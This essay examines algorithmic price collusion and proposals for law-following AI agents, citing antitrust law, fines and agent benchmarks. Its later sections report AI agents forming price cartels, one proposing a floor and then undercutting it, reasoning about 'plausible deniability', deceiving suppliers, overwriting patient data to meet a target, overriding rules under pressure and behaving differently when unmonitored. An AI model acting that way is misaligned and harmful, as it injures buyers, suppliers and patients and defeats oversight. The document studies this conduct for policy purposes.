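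A rule about the discount factor δ would also be hard to apply to some software. The average-reward method in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* has no discount factor, because it maximizes average profit over time. A language model is given a discount factor only as a sentence in its prompt, and such a sentence hardly changed GPT-4's prices.

An agent that ignores the future also makes ordinary business mistakes. Suppose a hotel has one room left for a festival night. One guest offers 100 today, and another has an even chance of offering 250 tomorrow. Waiting is worth 125 on average, but an agent with a δ of zero takes the 100. A subscription service may lose 5 on a new customer in the first month and earn 2 in each of the next ten. The agent would never accept the first-month loss, although both the firm and its customers would benefit.

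Online marketplaces can give sellers further reasons to look ahead. *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing* (Bar-Isaac and Shelegia, 2025) studies platforms that rank sellers by past sales, where a seller may charge less now to gain exposure later. An agent that gives no weight to later periods would not make that trade-off. A better design would let the agent plan for its own stock and customers while treating rivals' prices as given, but Chassang and Ortner found it difficult to allow such planning without allowing collusion again.

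### Changing the market instead of the agent

A marketplace can make undercutting more profitable without changing the sellers' software. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) tested two display rules that do this. In an earlier version (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020), which used Q-learners in the standard market, the average price without steering was 1.682.

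Showing customers only the cheapest seller cut prices by 7 percent, but the benefit to customers also fell by about 7 percent. When the products were more alike, the same rule raised the benefit by 35 percent.

Under the second rule, the platform keeps displaying the cheapest seller as long as that seller does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin, such as 0.30. If the cost is 1, a displayed seller that charges 1.30 is safe, since a rival would have to sell below cost to displace it. That seller earns about 0.283 per period, while two colluding sellers who took turns at the display would average at most 0.276 each. Breaking away from collusion is therefore more profitable however patient the sellers are, and in theory competition for the display drives the price down to cost.

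In simulations where 96 percent of customers saw only the displayed seller, this second rule cut prices by about 18 percent, to roughly 1.38, and raised the benefit to customers by 25 percent. The benefit rose by up to 50 percent when the agents could also see which seller held the advantage. But when all customers saw only one seller, prices jumped back up. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to a learning problem, because a seller with no customers learns nothing from small price changes. The model also leaves out loyalty, since its customers stay for only one period.

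A platform needs a reason to adopt such a rule. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) notes that a monopoly platform paid by commission gains from higher prices, and that independent software vendors may also steer their clients away from price wars. In Johnson and colleagues' standard market, with 70 percent of customers seeing only the displayed seller, the second rule would reduce the platform's revenue unless each 1 percent improvement for customers attracted about 2 percent more shoppers. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) finds that the goal of a platform's recommendation software significantly affects the prices that sellers' algorithms reach, so the platform may itself contribute to high prices.

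A platform could also impose something like a price cap. In *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022), a learning algorithm sets a ceiling that depends on the prices sellers post, and customers see only the sellers at or below it. The platform cannot observe the sellers' costs, so it needs one rule that works whether costs are high or low.

Gal suggests two more drastic measures, without necessarily advocating either. In one, a regulator freezes one competitor's price, so its rival could undercut it without fear of retaliation. The other is a disruptive algorithm, an extra seller whose erratic prices make coordination harder. Gal notes that this would require heavy intervention, because the government would have to run or subsidize the seller.

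Garra's random third seller comes close to a test of the disruptive algorithm. Ordinary competition from a third seller lowers the competitive price by only 0.084, but the P1 agents' price fell by 0.405. The agents also nearly stopped following each other's price cuts. After one firm cut its price by 0.10, the other's next price was about 0.017 lower without the third seller and 0.002 lower with it. However, the third seller's prices varied little, staying within 0.05 of 1.473, so its effect may have come mainly from adding a competitor that never joined in the high prices. A government could also achieve this by making it easier for new firms to enter the market.

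## AI agents designed to obey the law

A price cap or a penalty covers one harm, which its designer has to describe in advance. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, instead proposes that AI agents should refuse illegal acts of any kind, even when their principal orders the act or would profit from it.

An "AI agent" here means a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Besides setting prices, such an agent could email competitors, bargain with suppliers and sign contracts. The main argument for giving it a general duty to obey the law, rather than a list of forbidden acts, is that nobody could list every offence it could commit.

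### Loyal agents and henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and follows the principal's instructions. The developer of a loyal agent still has to decide what it does when breaking the law would benefit the principal. An agent they call an AI henchman treats the law purely as a source of risk to its principal, like a drug smuggler who obeys the speed limit because he could lose his cargo in a traffic stop. A law-following agent treats the law as a limit on what it may do for its principal.

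Suppose that in the standard simulated market a rival offers to fix prices at the joint-monopoly level. Accepting would raise the firm's profit from 0.223 to 0.337 per period, and getting caught would cost it 1. A henchman, which breaks the law whenever that earns more, accepts if the chance of getting caught is below 11.4 percent per period. A law-following agent refuses even if nobody could find out. An agent with a penalty in its objective is a henchman, because it breaks the rule and pays the penalty whenever that is more profitable. An agent with a hard constraint never breaks the one rule it was given, but the constraint doesn't stop it from breaking others.

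The distinction is old in jurisprudence. The article's preprint, *Law-Following AI* (2025), links the henchman to Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who studies the law only to predict the consequences for himself. It links the law-following agent to what the philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view, the attitude of people who use a rule to guide and judge conduct.

American agency law limits the loyalty that employees and other human agents owe their principals. An agent has no duty to carry out an unlawful instruction and cannot escape liability by citing the principal's orders. A subordinate therefore has no duty to obey a sales manager who says to call a competitor and fix prices. O'Keefe and colleagues want the same limit for software, which the threat of prison does not deter.

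### How this differs from a rule for one task

Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined that programmers would translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made this unnecessary, because a model can read a statute, search for relevant cases and consult a lawyer when the answer is unclear. The developer would instead train the agent to obey the law in general. The table compares this approach with two narrower constraints.

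| Situation | Ban on messages to rivals | Cap on the agent's own price | Law-following agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival emails a proposal for a price floor | stops the agent from accepting by message | allows an agreement below the cap | refuses |
| The agent finds that matching price rises pays | no effect | limits the overcharge | no effect |
| The owner orders it to defraud a supplier | no effect | no effect | refuses |
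| Lawmakers prohibit tacit collusion | a programmer must write a new rule | a programmer must check the cap | applies the new law |

If lawmakers adopted a ban like Harrington's on certain pricing rules, law-following agents could in principle comply without new code. They might not comply well, because instructions to avoid tacit collusion had conflicting effects on different language models.

A Q-learner can't be law-following in this sense, because it sets prices from a table of 3,375 numbers and can't read a statute. Its owner could let a language model veto its prices, but the model would need a legal ground for each veto.

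### Which laws, and whether antitrust is one of them

O'Keefe and colleagues give central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (which covers wrongs such as negligence) priority over what they call niche areas, and they do not insist that agents obey every law. They are also undecided about how strictly agents should obey. The preprint stated that agents should be permitted to run some legal risk, but the published version only leaves that possibility open.

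The article's main text never mentions antitrust, and its criteria cover only part of the subject. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is a felony in the United States, and people go to prison for it, so it plausibly belongs to the core of criminal law. Much of the rest of antitrust is specialist work, such as deciding whether an exclusive supply contract harms competition. A law-following agent might therefore refuse to join a cartel but have no duty to comply with the rest of antitrust law.

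O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for their design is strongest where agents exercise government power, rather than in commercial settings such as pricing, because immunity rules often protect officials from lawsuits. They are unsure when the law should require private firms to use it.

### Duties without rights

Existing law puts duties on the people and companies behind the software. O'Keefe and colleagues would also put duties on the agent itself by making it a "legal actor", which means that the law attributes actions to it and judges whether they break its duties. The agent would not need rights as well. The law already separates rights from duties for young children, who have many rights and few duties. *Law-Following AI* also answers the objection that software is a tool, like a knife. If a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract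 its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) considers holding an AI agent legally responsible without making it a legal person the most feasible part of the proposal, because comparable arrangements exist. In Spain, an investment fund or a community of flat owners is not a legal person, but it has a tax number, can hold separate assets, and can be sued and fined in its own name. Authorised unit trusts in the UK work similarly. A regulator could license an AI agent on these terms, take fines from a fund attached to it, and withdraw the licence if it kept trying to break the law.

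Buyers' losses from price fixing grow with every sale at the inflated price. If the fund were small, most of those losses would go uncompensated unless the owner remained liable too. O'Keefe and colleagues intend owners and developers to remain accountable.

Lawmakers could require those who develop, possess, deploy or use an AI agent to ensure that it is law-following. They could enforce this duty after the event, by making a firm liable when its agent breaks the law, or beforehand, by requiring the agent to pass an evaluation. O'Keefe and colleagues favour evaluations for high-stakes government work. For private firms they also suggest milder rules, such as making developers disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably they follow them. They also propose cancelling contracts obtained by agents that are not law-following, but this would add little for pricing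 agents, since courts already refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements.

### A rival proposes a price floor

Imagine three vending machines on one street. Each operator uses an AI agent and pays $1.50 for each bottled drink. One agent emails the others to propose that nobody sell below $2.15.

If a competitor offers to agree on a price floor of, say, $2.15, a law-following agent refuses, even if its owner has told it to accept such offers. The agent does not need to know the competitive price or anyone's demand to do this. In the United States, competitors commit the offence as soon as they agree on the floor, whether or not the price is reasonable or the sellers stick to the agreement.

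How an agent refuses an invitation to collude also matters. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which a shared booking system had sent travel agencies a message about a limit on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless, for example, they had publicly distanced themselves from it or reported it. An agent that silently deletes such an invitation may therefore expose its owner to liability in Europe. The agent should reply that it will set its own prices, and it should also keep a record and alert a human.

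A proposal to fix prices can be unlawful even if everyone turns it down. In *United States v. American Airlines* (1984), a US appeals court ruled that because two airlines together dominated their hub airport, one asking the other to raise fares could amount to attempted monopolization, even though the other refused. A law-following agent must therefore neither make nor accept such proposals.

### Price agreements between agents in simulated businesses

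Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has put language models in almost exactly this position. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It orders stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers. Its task is to make as much money as it can, and its score is its final bank balance.

A competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several models' machines at the same location. TechFeed reports that the agents can email, trade with and pay each other. In the July 2026 round, each agent knew that its competitors were AI agents, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

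| Arena round (2026) | Models | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and others | Opus 4.6 formed a cartel |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed them, Opus 4.8 accepted some, GPT-5.5 accepted none |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a floor and undercut it |
| September | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 | none |

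The Claude models come from Anthropic, the GPT models from OpenAI, Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Grok from xAI. Futurism covered the February cartel.

The July round supplied the prices in the example above. According to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the $2.15 floor and promised that all three would sell out at a profit within days. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol then charged $2.14. The cut reduced its margin from 65 to 64 cents a bottle, but would have tripled its sales if every customer bought from the cheapest machine. Human managers who made the same deal could not have used breaking it a moment later as a defence. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's balance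 as $11,182, but that figure matches its score in the single-player game.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in five runs. In the company's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This may be partly because Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, though the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

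In one run, Fable 5 described price fixing in its reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". But later in the same run it considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability", and reasoned that at worst the rival would ignore the proposal. Under real law, such a proposal can be illegal even if the rival doesn't accept it, as in the American Airlines case. Despite the cartels, Fable 5 finished behind both competitors.

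Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it does, which is how a henchman would behave. But Fable 5's reasoning treated simulated customers as unreal, and an agent that believes nobody can get hurt may behave worse than it would in a real shop.

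The newest results are better on pricing. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) reports no collusion in four games. GPT-6 Sol won three of them and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. However, all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A ban on contacting rivals would not have prevented any of this, but an agent designed to obey the law would have had to consider whether each act was fraud.

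Four games are too few to show that the newest models have stopped fixing prices. Models have also fixed prices in settings other than vending machines. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, describes eight-round auctions in which bidders could message each other. Every model tested used the messages to negotiate and enforce price floors, although no instruction suggested it.

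### What developers already tell their models

Developers were asking their models to respect the law well before these tests. Anthropic trains Claude on a list of principles it calls a constitution. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a principle from the 2023 version that favors the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". This principle only compares responses, so it doesn't prohibit any of them outright.

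The February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, was firmer. It required models to comply with applicable laws, which ruled out illegal actions as well as illegal content. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, inside firm boundaries that the company sets. O'Keefe and colleagues also recommend loyalty within limits, but they want the limits to come from public law.

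A 2024 draft of an EU code of practice for general-purpose AI listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers should assess, and defined it partly as acting without reasonable regard to the duties that similar persons would have. By that definition, an agent that emails a rival to fix prices is lawless, but one that matches a rival's price without any contact is not, because a shopkeeper is allowed to do the same.

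Published rules for a model are weak evidence of how it behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues say it is unclear how well deployed models follow the law, and Anthropic's models proposed or accepted cartels most often in the June tests.

### Whether software can make an agreement

If two agents exchange emails and settle on a price floor of $2.15, it is not obvious who has agreed. According to Harrington, managers who did not foresee what their software would do had no mutual understanding, and a court is unlikely to find one in the programs themselves. For example, a Q-learner's table of estimated profits contains no belief about what its rival has promised.

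Harrington was writing about programs that exchange only prices. A language model that writes "agreed, nobody goes below $2.15" in an email looks much more like a party to a deal, and a court might treat the email as the firm's own, as it would an employee's. But if the owner did not know about the exchange, the defence could still argue that no human had agreed to anything.

O'Keefe and colleagues would close this gap by asking whether a human who did the same things would be breaking the law. *Law-Following AI* suggests several ways to handle offences that depend on a state of mind:

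- A court could infer knowledge from what the agent had in front of it, and intent from its instructions and training.
- It could use the agent's written reasoning as evidence, much as it would use a person's notes.
- Researchers might eventually find evidence in the model's internal activity.
- Lawmakers could drop the mental element and define a parallel offence for AI agents that depends only on conduct and on what a reasonable person would have expected to follow.

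Any of the four would probably be enough for the emails, in which one agent proposed a price floor and another accepted. Two managers who wrote the same words would have committed a crime. The third would be awkward to apply today, but the parallel offence would not require a debate about whether software understands anything.

The comparison with humans does not address tacit collusion, however, because, like Ohlhausen's test with Bob, it permits software to do whatever human managers may lawfully do. Resolving Harrington's doubt about mutual understanding would therefore not be enough to establish liability, since the conduct would still be legal for anybody.

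### The agent learns to match price rises

In the same example without the emails, the three machines have been selling drinks at $1.70 when one operator's agent raises its price to $2.15. The other two agents have learned from earlier months that if they match an increase, the higher price lasts, and that if they undercut it, everyone is back at $1.70 within days, so both match. Each operator's margin rises from 20 to 65 cents a bottle, and customers pay the same price they would have paid under the cartel.

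A law-following agent checks whether a profitable price is legal, finds that it has made no agreement with competitors, and sets that price. Because it is also loyal, it arguably has to, since declining a lawful profit would fail to serve its principal. An AI henchman, which is loyal but indifferent to the law, would set the same price, so designing the agent to obey the law has no effect here.

One episode from the June tests falls between the two cases. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5, when invited to join a cartel, replied that it would not enter into any agreement to fix prices. Its private reasoning was that "matching their higher prices rather than undercutting would likely maximize profit for everyone".

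An American plaintiff might argue that the matching amounted to acceptance by conduct. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), film distributors received the same letter proposing restrictions on cheap cinemas, then followed it. The Supreme Court held that knowingly joining such a plan could be a conspiracy even without a prior agreement. Fable 5's written refusal would help the defence, but its reasoning would help the plaintiff. Without the invitation, the same prices would have been lawful, so a careful law-following agent should be more cautious about matching prices after it receives a proposal than before.

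### Letter, likely interpretation or purpose

"Obey the law" could mean following its wording, the interpretation a court would probably give it, or its purpose. All three readings lead the agent to refuse the emailed price floor, but they lead to different decisions about price matching.

The literal text of competition law is a poor guide for a pricing agent. The Sherman Act prohibits "every contract" in restraint of trade, and any contract restrains someone. An agent that read this literally might refuse to sign an ordinary order for drinks, because the supplier could no longer sell those bottles to anyone else. Courts avoid such results by interpreting the Act to prohibit only unreasonable restraints. The same agent would match competitors' price rises, because matching is not a contract.

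O'Keefe and colleagues discuss having the agent predict what a court would decide, but say it should not assume that it could bribe a judge, commit perjury or hide evidence. The last restriction matters most for pricing, because cartels depend on secrecy. An agent that asked only whether its owner would lose in court might accept a well-hidden agreement, but would refuse it if it had to assume that the court would see every email. Matching a competitor's prices remains lawful under this test, because courts tolerate it even when it is plainly deliberate.

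They also consider letting the agent rely on its own reading of the law, but worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. For example, an agent convinced by Sethi's theory that tacit collusion is already illegal would refuse to match its rivals' prices, while an agent from another developer might reject the theory and match them. Neither owner would know in advance which kind of agent they were getting.

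An agent that followed the law's purpose could go further. If antitrust law exists to protect buyers from inflated prices, the agent should refuse to match such prices even without an agreement. But it would need to decide how high a price is too high, which requires knowing the competitive price, and nobody observes that. It would also have to choose between conflicting accounts of what antitrust is for. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent able to follow the spirit of the law must already make moral and social judgements, so aligning it with the law's purpose means aligning it with values, the controversial task that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid.

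The objection is right about tacit collusion but too broad as a general claim. Judges routinely interpret statutes by their purpose, within limits set by the text and earlier decisions. An agent that did the same for tacit collusion would have no such decision to build on, because courts have considered the practice for decades and have not prohibited it. The most defensible instruction for a pricing agent is therefore to predict how courts would rule. The agent's owner can anticipate the result, and a legislature that dislikes the result can change the law.

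*Law-Following AI* warns that, under the prediction approach, a single trial judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. If a judge adopted Sethi's theory, pricing agents across the country might stop matching each other's prices overnight, then start again if the ruling were overturned on appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law for such agents to a panel of judges chosen at random.

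They also foresee that law-following agents will be good at finding gaps in the law, because these agents can pursue their goals only by lawful means. They leave open how lawmakers could detect and close such gaps quickly. Tacit collusion is a well-known gap that lawmakers have still not closed.

### Whether obedience would last

O'Keefe and colleagues describe alignment with the law as more legitimate than alignment with a developer's chosen values, and as especially tractable. Hernandez Delgado accepts much of the legal argument but mainly criticizes the training, finding no technical reason to think a model would absorb laws more reliably than values. Models have behaved well when they detected a test and differently when they detected no monitoring. In experiments at Anthropic in 2025, agents used deception and blackmail unprompted, often despite explicit prohibitions. Hernandez Delgado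 calls the danger "performative compliance", in which an agent has learned to look lawful under evaluation.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that agents will not follow the law by default and that current training methods offer no strong guarantee that they will. They favor law over values largely because law is more legitimate. Elected legislatures make laws, people agree on where to find them, and courts settle disputes about what they mean, whereas a small group of employees chooses a developer's values. Those advantages remain even if laws are as hard to instil as values, but they don't make the agent obey.

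Laws also differ between countries, as Hernandez Delgado points out. The EU's concept of a concerted practice, for example, covers conduct that American law may not. A retailer that sells in both the EU and the US would need an agent that can tell which rules apply to each message. O'Keefe and colleagues add that under an authoritarian government, an agent that rigorously obeys the law could become an instrument of repression.

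Hernandez Delgado proposes detecting performative compliance with a benchmark for agents whose respect for the law depends on the context, and with monitoring after release. Both should work fairly well for explicit price fixing, because language-model agents usually leave messages behind when they make an agreement. An owner could also send its own agent fake proposals from an invented competitor during normal trading, so that the agent could not easily tell a test from a real offer. This test would not work on an agent that silently matches its rivals' prices, because that agent would have broken no law.

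## Whether a legal constraint can bind an agent that maximizes its owner's profit

An agent that silently matches its rivals' prices breaks no law and earns its owner more money, so neither the law nor the owner gives it a reason to stop. A sceptic about compliance by design can build a general argument on this:

1. The agent values only its owner's profit.
2. The law can therefore reach it only as a cost, such as an expected fine, or as a constraint that somebody installs.
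3. Tacit collusion is lawful, so it carries no legal cost.
4. The owner gains from any slack in a constraint, and so has no reason to install a tight one or keep it working.
5. A constraint therefore holds only as far as an outsider can verify it.

Whether a legal constraint holds depends more on the owner than on the software. If a developer deletes every price above 1.563 from a Q-learner's list, the agent cannot charge 1.60, however profitable that would be. But the owner can put the deleted prices back, and an outsider who sees only the firm's prices could not be sure why they had risen.

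### How large a fine would have to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A would-be offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected punishment, so a fine deters the offence when

probability of detection × fine > gain

In the standard simulated market with 100 customers per period, each firm earns 22.30 per period under competition and 33.75 if both charge the joint-monopoly price, a gain of 11.45. If an authority has a 10 percent chance of detecting the collusion in any period, the fine must exceed 11.45 / 0.10 = 114.5, or about five periods of competitive profit, to make collusion unprofitable on average. At a 1 percent chance, it must exceed 1,145.

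Becker pointed out that catching offenders costs the public money, while a fine only transfers it. The cheapest policy is therefore to catch few offenders and fine them heavily, but the law limits how large fines can be. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a firm up to 10 percent of its global turnover, according to its guide *Pricing algorithms and competition law* (2024). At the joint-monopoly price, a firm's revenue is about 70.2 per period, so the gain from collusion is 16.3 percent of revenue. The maximum fine takes back about seven months of that gain, so a firm that colludes for two years before the CMA catches it keeps more than two thirds of the gain. The firm could lose more if customers sue for damages, or if it sells other products, because their turnover raises the maximum fine.

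Becker's offender also knows the probability of being caught, whereas a learning agent learns only from its own experience. If the chance of detection is 0.1 percent per period, about three quarters of 300-period runs will end without a fine. The threat of a fine may still influence the owner who chooses the software. But for the agent to respond to it, somebody must build the legal cost in step 2 into the agent's reward by subtracting the expected fine every period, as Garra's simulated regulator did.

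### Prices and sanctions

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which people pay for doing something the law permits, such as parking at a meter, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something it forbids, such as blocking a fire exit. A price rises gradually with the conduct, while a sanction jumps as soon as someone breaks the law. Cooter recommended prices where officials can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is right, and sanctions where they know what conduct is right but cannot easily measure the harm.

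A fixed fine and a penalty that rises with the overcharge fail differently when officials get the numbers wrong. Suppose the law imposes a fine of 150 for colluding at any price above the competitive one, and the gain from colluding is 11.45. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected fine is 15, so both firms comply. They still comply at 8 percent, where the expected fine is 12. At 7 percent the expected fine is 10.5, which is less than the gain, and the firms go straight to the joint-monopoly price. A penalty that rises with the overcharge does not cause such a sudden jump, but every error in its rate moves the price a little.

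Firms currently face neither a charge nor a sanction for tacit collusion. Officials cannot easily set a charge because the harm depends on a competitive price that nobody observes. They cannot apply a sanction because courts have never said how firms that watch each other should set their prices instead.

Cooter's distinction between prices and sanctions matters less to an agent that values only profit, since it treats a sanction as a price that jumps when conduct becomes illegal. A law-following agent would comply regardless of the size of the fine.

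### Whether tacit collusion really costs nothing

Step 3 is nearly right, but the UK has a partial exception. The CMA can open a market investigation into a whole industry, and its *AI and collusion* (2026) notes that it may be able to remedy coordination this way without establishing that the firms reached any common understanding. Such an investigation changes how the market works in future but leads to no fines for past conduct, so a firm that expects one next year still keeps this year's extra profit. The firm ends up worse off than if it had competed only if the inquiry is expensive or the remedy goes beyond restoring competition, for example by forcing it to sell part of its business.

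Step 4 treats the owner as a single person, but in most firms managers choose the software, and they can lose more than their share of the profit. For example, the CMA brought a case in 2016 against two online poster sellers that had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site and used software to keep to the agreement. The CMA fined one company, and its managing director was banned from running any UK company for five years.

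Suppose a manager's bonus is 5 percent of the extra profit. Collusion at the joint-monopoly price is then worth about 0.57 per period to the manager, so with a 10 percent chance of detection, a personal loss worth more than 5.7 would deter it. A fine on the firm would have to be 20 times as large. A firm can also find a way to pay a manager's fine, but it cannot serve the ban in the manager's place.

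Strict personal liability works for price fixing by agreement, but a manager who buys a learning agent and watches profits rise has made no agreement with anyone. The CMA's 2024 guide warns that "not knowing what an algorithm is doing is no excuse", but the conduct it describes is price fixing and the sharing of confidential information. Strict personal liability for agreements could make tacit collusion more attractive to managers, because it offers much of the same profit without the risk.

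Reputation has a similar limit. Customers may punish a firm for overcharging whether or not it broke the law, but in the standard market they see only two sellers charging about 1.775. Someone has to establish that this price is too high before anyone can be angry about it, and that is the verification step 5 calls for.

### Who answers for the agent

American law holds a company criminally liable for offences its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, but prosecutors have discretion over whether to charge the company. On 12 November 2024 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division updated its guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance programme (McGuireWoods, *DOJ Antitrust Division Compliance Guidance Addresses Evolving Technology and Criminal Division Priorities*, 2024). The guidance now covers AI and algorithmic pricing.

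Prosecutors will ask which technologies a company uses, whether it assessed their antitrust risk when it deployed them, and what it did to reduce that risk. They will also ask whether compliance staff took part and whether employee training covers these risks, according to Linklaters' *Updated Guidance from the DOJ Antitrust Division on Corporate Compliance Programs*. The guidance gives revenue management software, the kind RealPage sells, as an example. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Updates Guidance on Antitrust Compliance Programs* (2024) explains that the answers can affect the decision to prosecute.

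In Becker's terms, the guidance lowers the expected punishment for careful firms. That helps little when a firm's agent colludes without an agreement, because the firm already faces no criminal charge. Testing might even be risky for such a firm. If it found that its agent kept prices high by punishing rivals, and went on using the agent, the test report could later serve as evidence of anticompetitive intent.

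The CMA's March 2026 guidance tells firms not to share confidential information with rivals, directly or through a vendor, and to be careful with software that their rivals also use. It also suggests auditing the data and statistical methods, testing different wordings of a language model's prompt, and adding explicit anti-collusion constraints. Testing wordings is useful because small differences in a prompt can change prices a lot. The constraints are less reliable, since instructions not to collude lowered some models' prices but raised another's. A firm that adds such an instruction without testing it may therefore still overcharge, even though it has followed the guidance.

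The CMA is also trying to raise the chance of detection. It pays up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and its leniency policy now covers firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Both measures rely on a person who knows about the offence, and there may be no such person when two learning agents collude on their own.

The CMA's testing powers are more relevant to software. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA test algorithms directly. That would make the CMA the outsider that step 5 requires.

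In the EU, much of the debate concerns how far a firm is responsible for software that makes its own decisions. Ezrachi and Stucke distinguish a "predictable agent", which a firm designs to react to the market in a known way, from a "digital eye", which receives a goal and works out its own strategy. *Algorithmic Collusion: Corporate Accountability and the Application of Art. 101 TFEU*, a commentary in the journal *European Papers*, argues that a firm is responsible for the effects of a predictable agent because it controls the agent and can foresee those effects. If the firm knows that the software signals price changes to competitors, its use could be a concerted practice. Even a firm that only responds to such signals may have to distance itself from them publicly.

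The commentary reaches the opposite result for the digital eye, because self-learning software does not follow the firm's instructions closely enough for its conduct to count as the firm's own. The software cannot be liable itself because it is not an undertaking. This would give firms an incentive to buy software they understand less well, since doing so could reduce their liability. To address this, the commentary proposes that firms have a duty to correct anticompetitive outcomes even when they programmed the software according to official guidelines.

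The European Commission considers companies fully accountable for what they do through algorithms and has several confidential investigations under way, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, says that regulators hold the business using the software responsible and that there are no EU infringement decisions in this area yet.

Holding a firm responsible for its pricing agent does not constrain the agent if its conduct is legal. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, finds that no EU or national authority has punished self-learning agents for colluding by themselves, and proposes interpreting Article 101 according to its purpose so that it covers them. Developers and users would then share liability under rules such as strict product liability, and firms would need audits and compliance certificates. Unless the offence is broadened in this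 way, the question of who is responsible for the agent matters only for explicit agreements and exchanges of information.

### How often agents break rules to reach a target

Step 1 describes a Q-learner exactly. Language models also learn other tendencies in training, and several research groups have measured how well these hold up when a model would have to break a rule to get a good result.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 simulated workplace tasks. Each gives the agent a role, legal or ethical rules, a set of files and a performance target that conflicts with the rules. In one task, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. The model MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the other 25 patients' test results on the grounds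 that they were probably data entry errors.

A panel of AI models judged whether each violation was intentional. Of the 12 models tested, nine broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. Grok 4.20 broke them in 62.8 percent of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 21.2 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 in none of its 80. Newer models were not reliably better than their predecessors, as the violation rate rose in four model families and fell in five.

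Each task came in two versions, one that demanded the outcome and one that only mentioned the target. Averaged across the models, the violation rate was about 33 percent with the demand and 29 percent without it. An agent can therefore break a rule even if its owner neither orders nor wants it to. Many of these models later judged their own runs unethical, so ignorance of the rule was often not the problem.

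Where the rule appears makes a large difference to whether an agent follows it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights in 97 office scenarios where an agent could not finish its task without breaking a rule. In one version, the user stated the rule in the instructions, and in another, it appeared only in an internal document that the agent had to consult. Half of the runs added pressure to finish, with an instruction not to stop early and automatic reminders whenever the agent stopped.

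| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3 percent of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule's text had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of these runs, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning 89 percent of the time. It usually gave the user's goal as its reason for overriding the rule.

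A ban on contacting competitors would probably work much better in the owner's instructions to a pricing agent than in the company's compliance manual. But the owner writes the instructions and, according to the sceptic, has the least reason to include the ban. Under pressure, models' violation rates for document rules ranged from 1.0 percent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b.

In a harsher test, *I must delete the evidence* (2026) told 16 models to protect a company's profits in a scenario that involved covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments, and seven did so systematically. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted. All 16 faced variations of a single scenario, so the results are weak evidence of how often models would help with an ordinary commercial offence.

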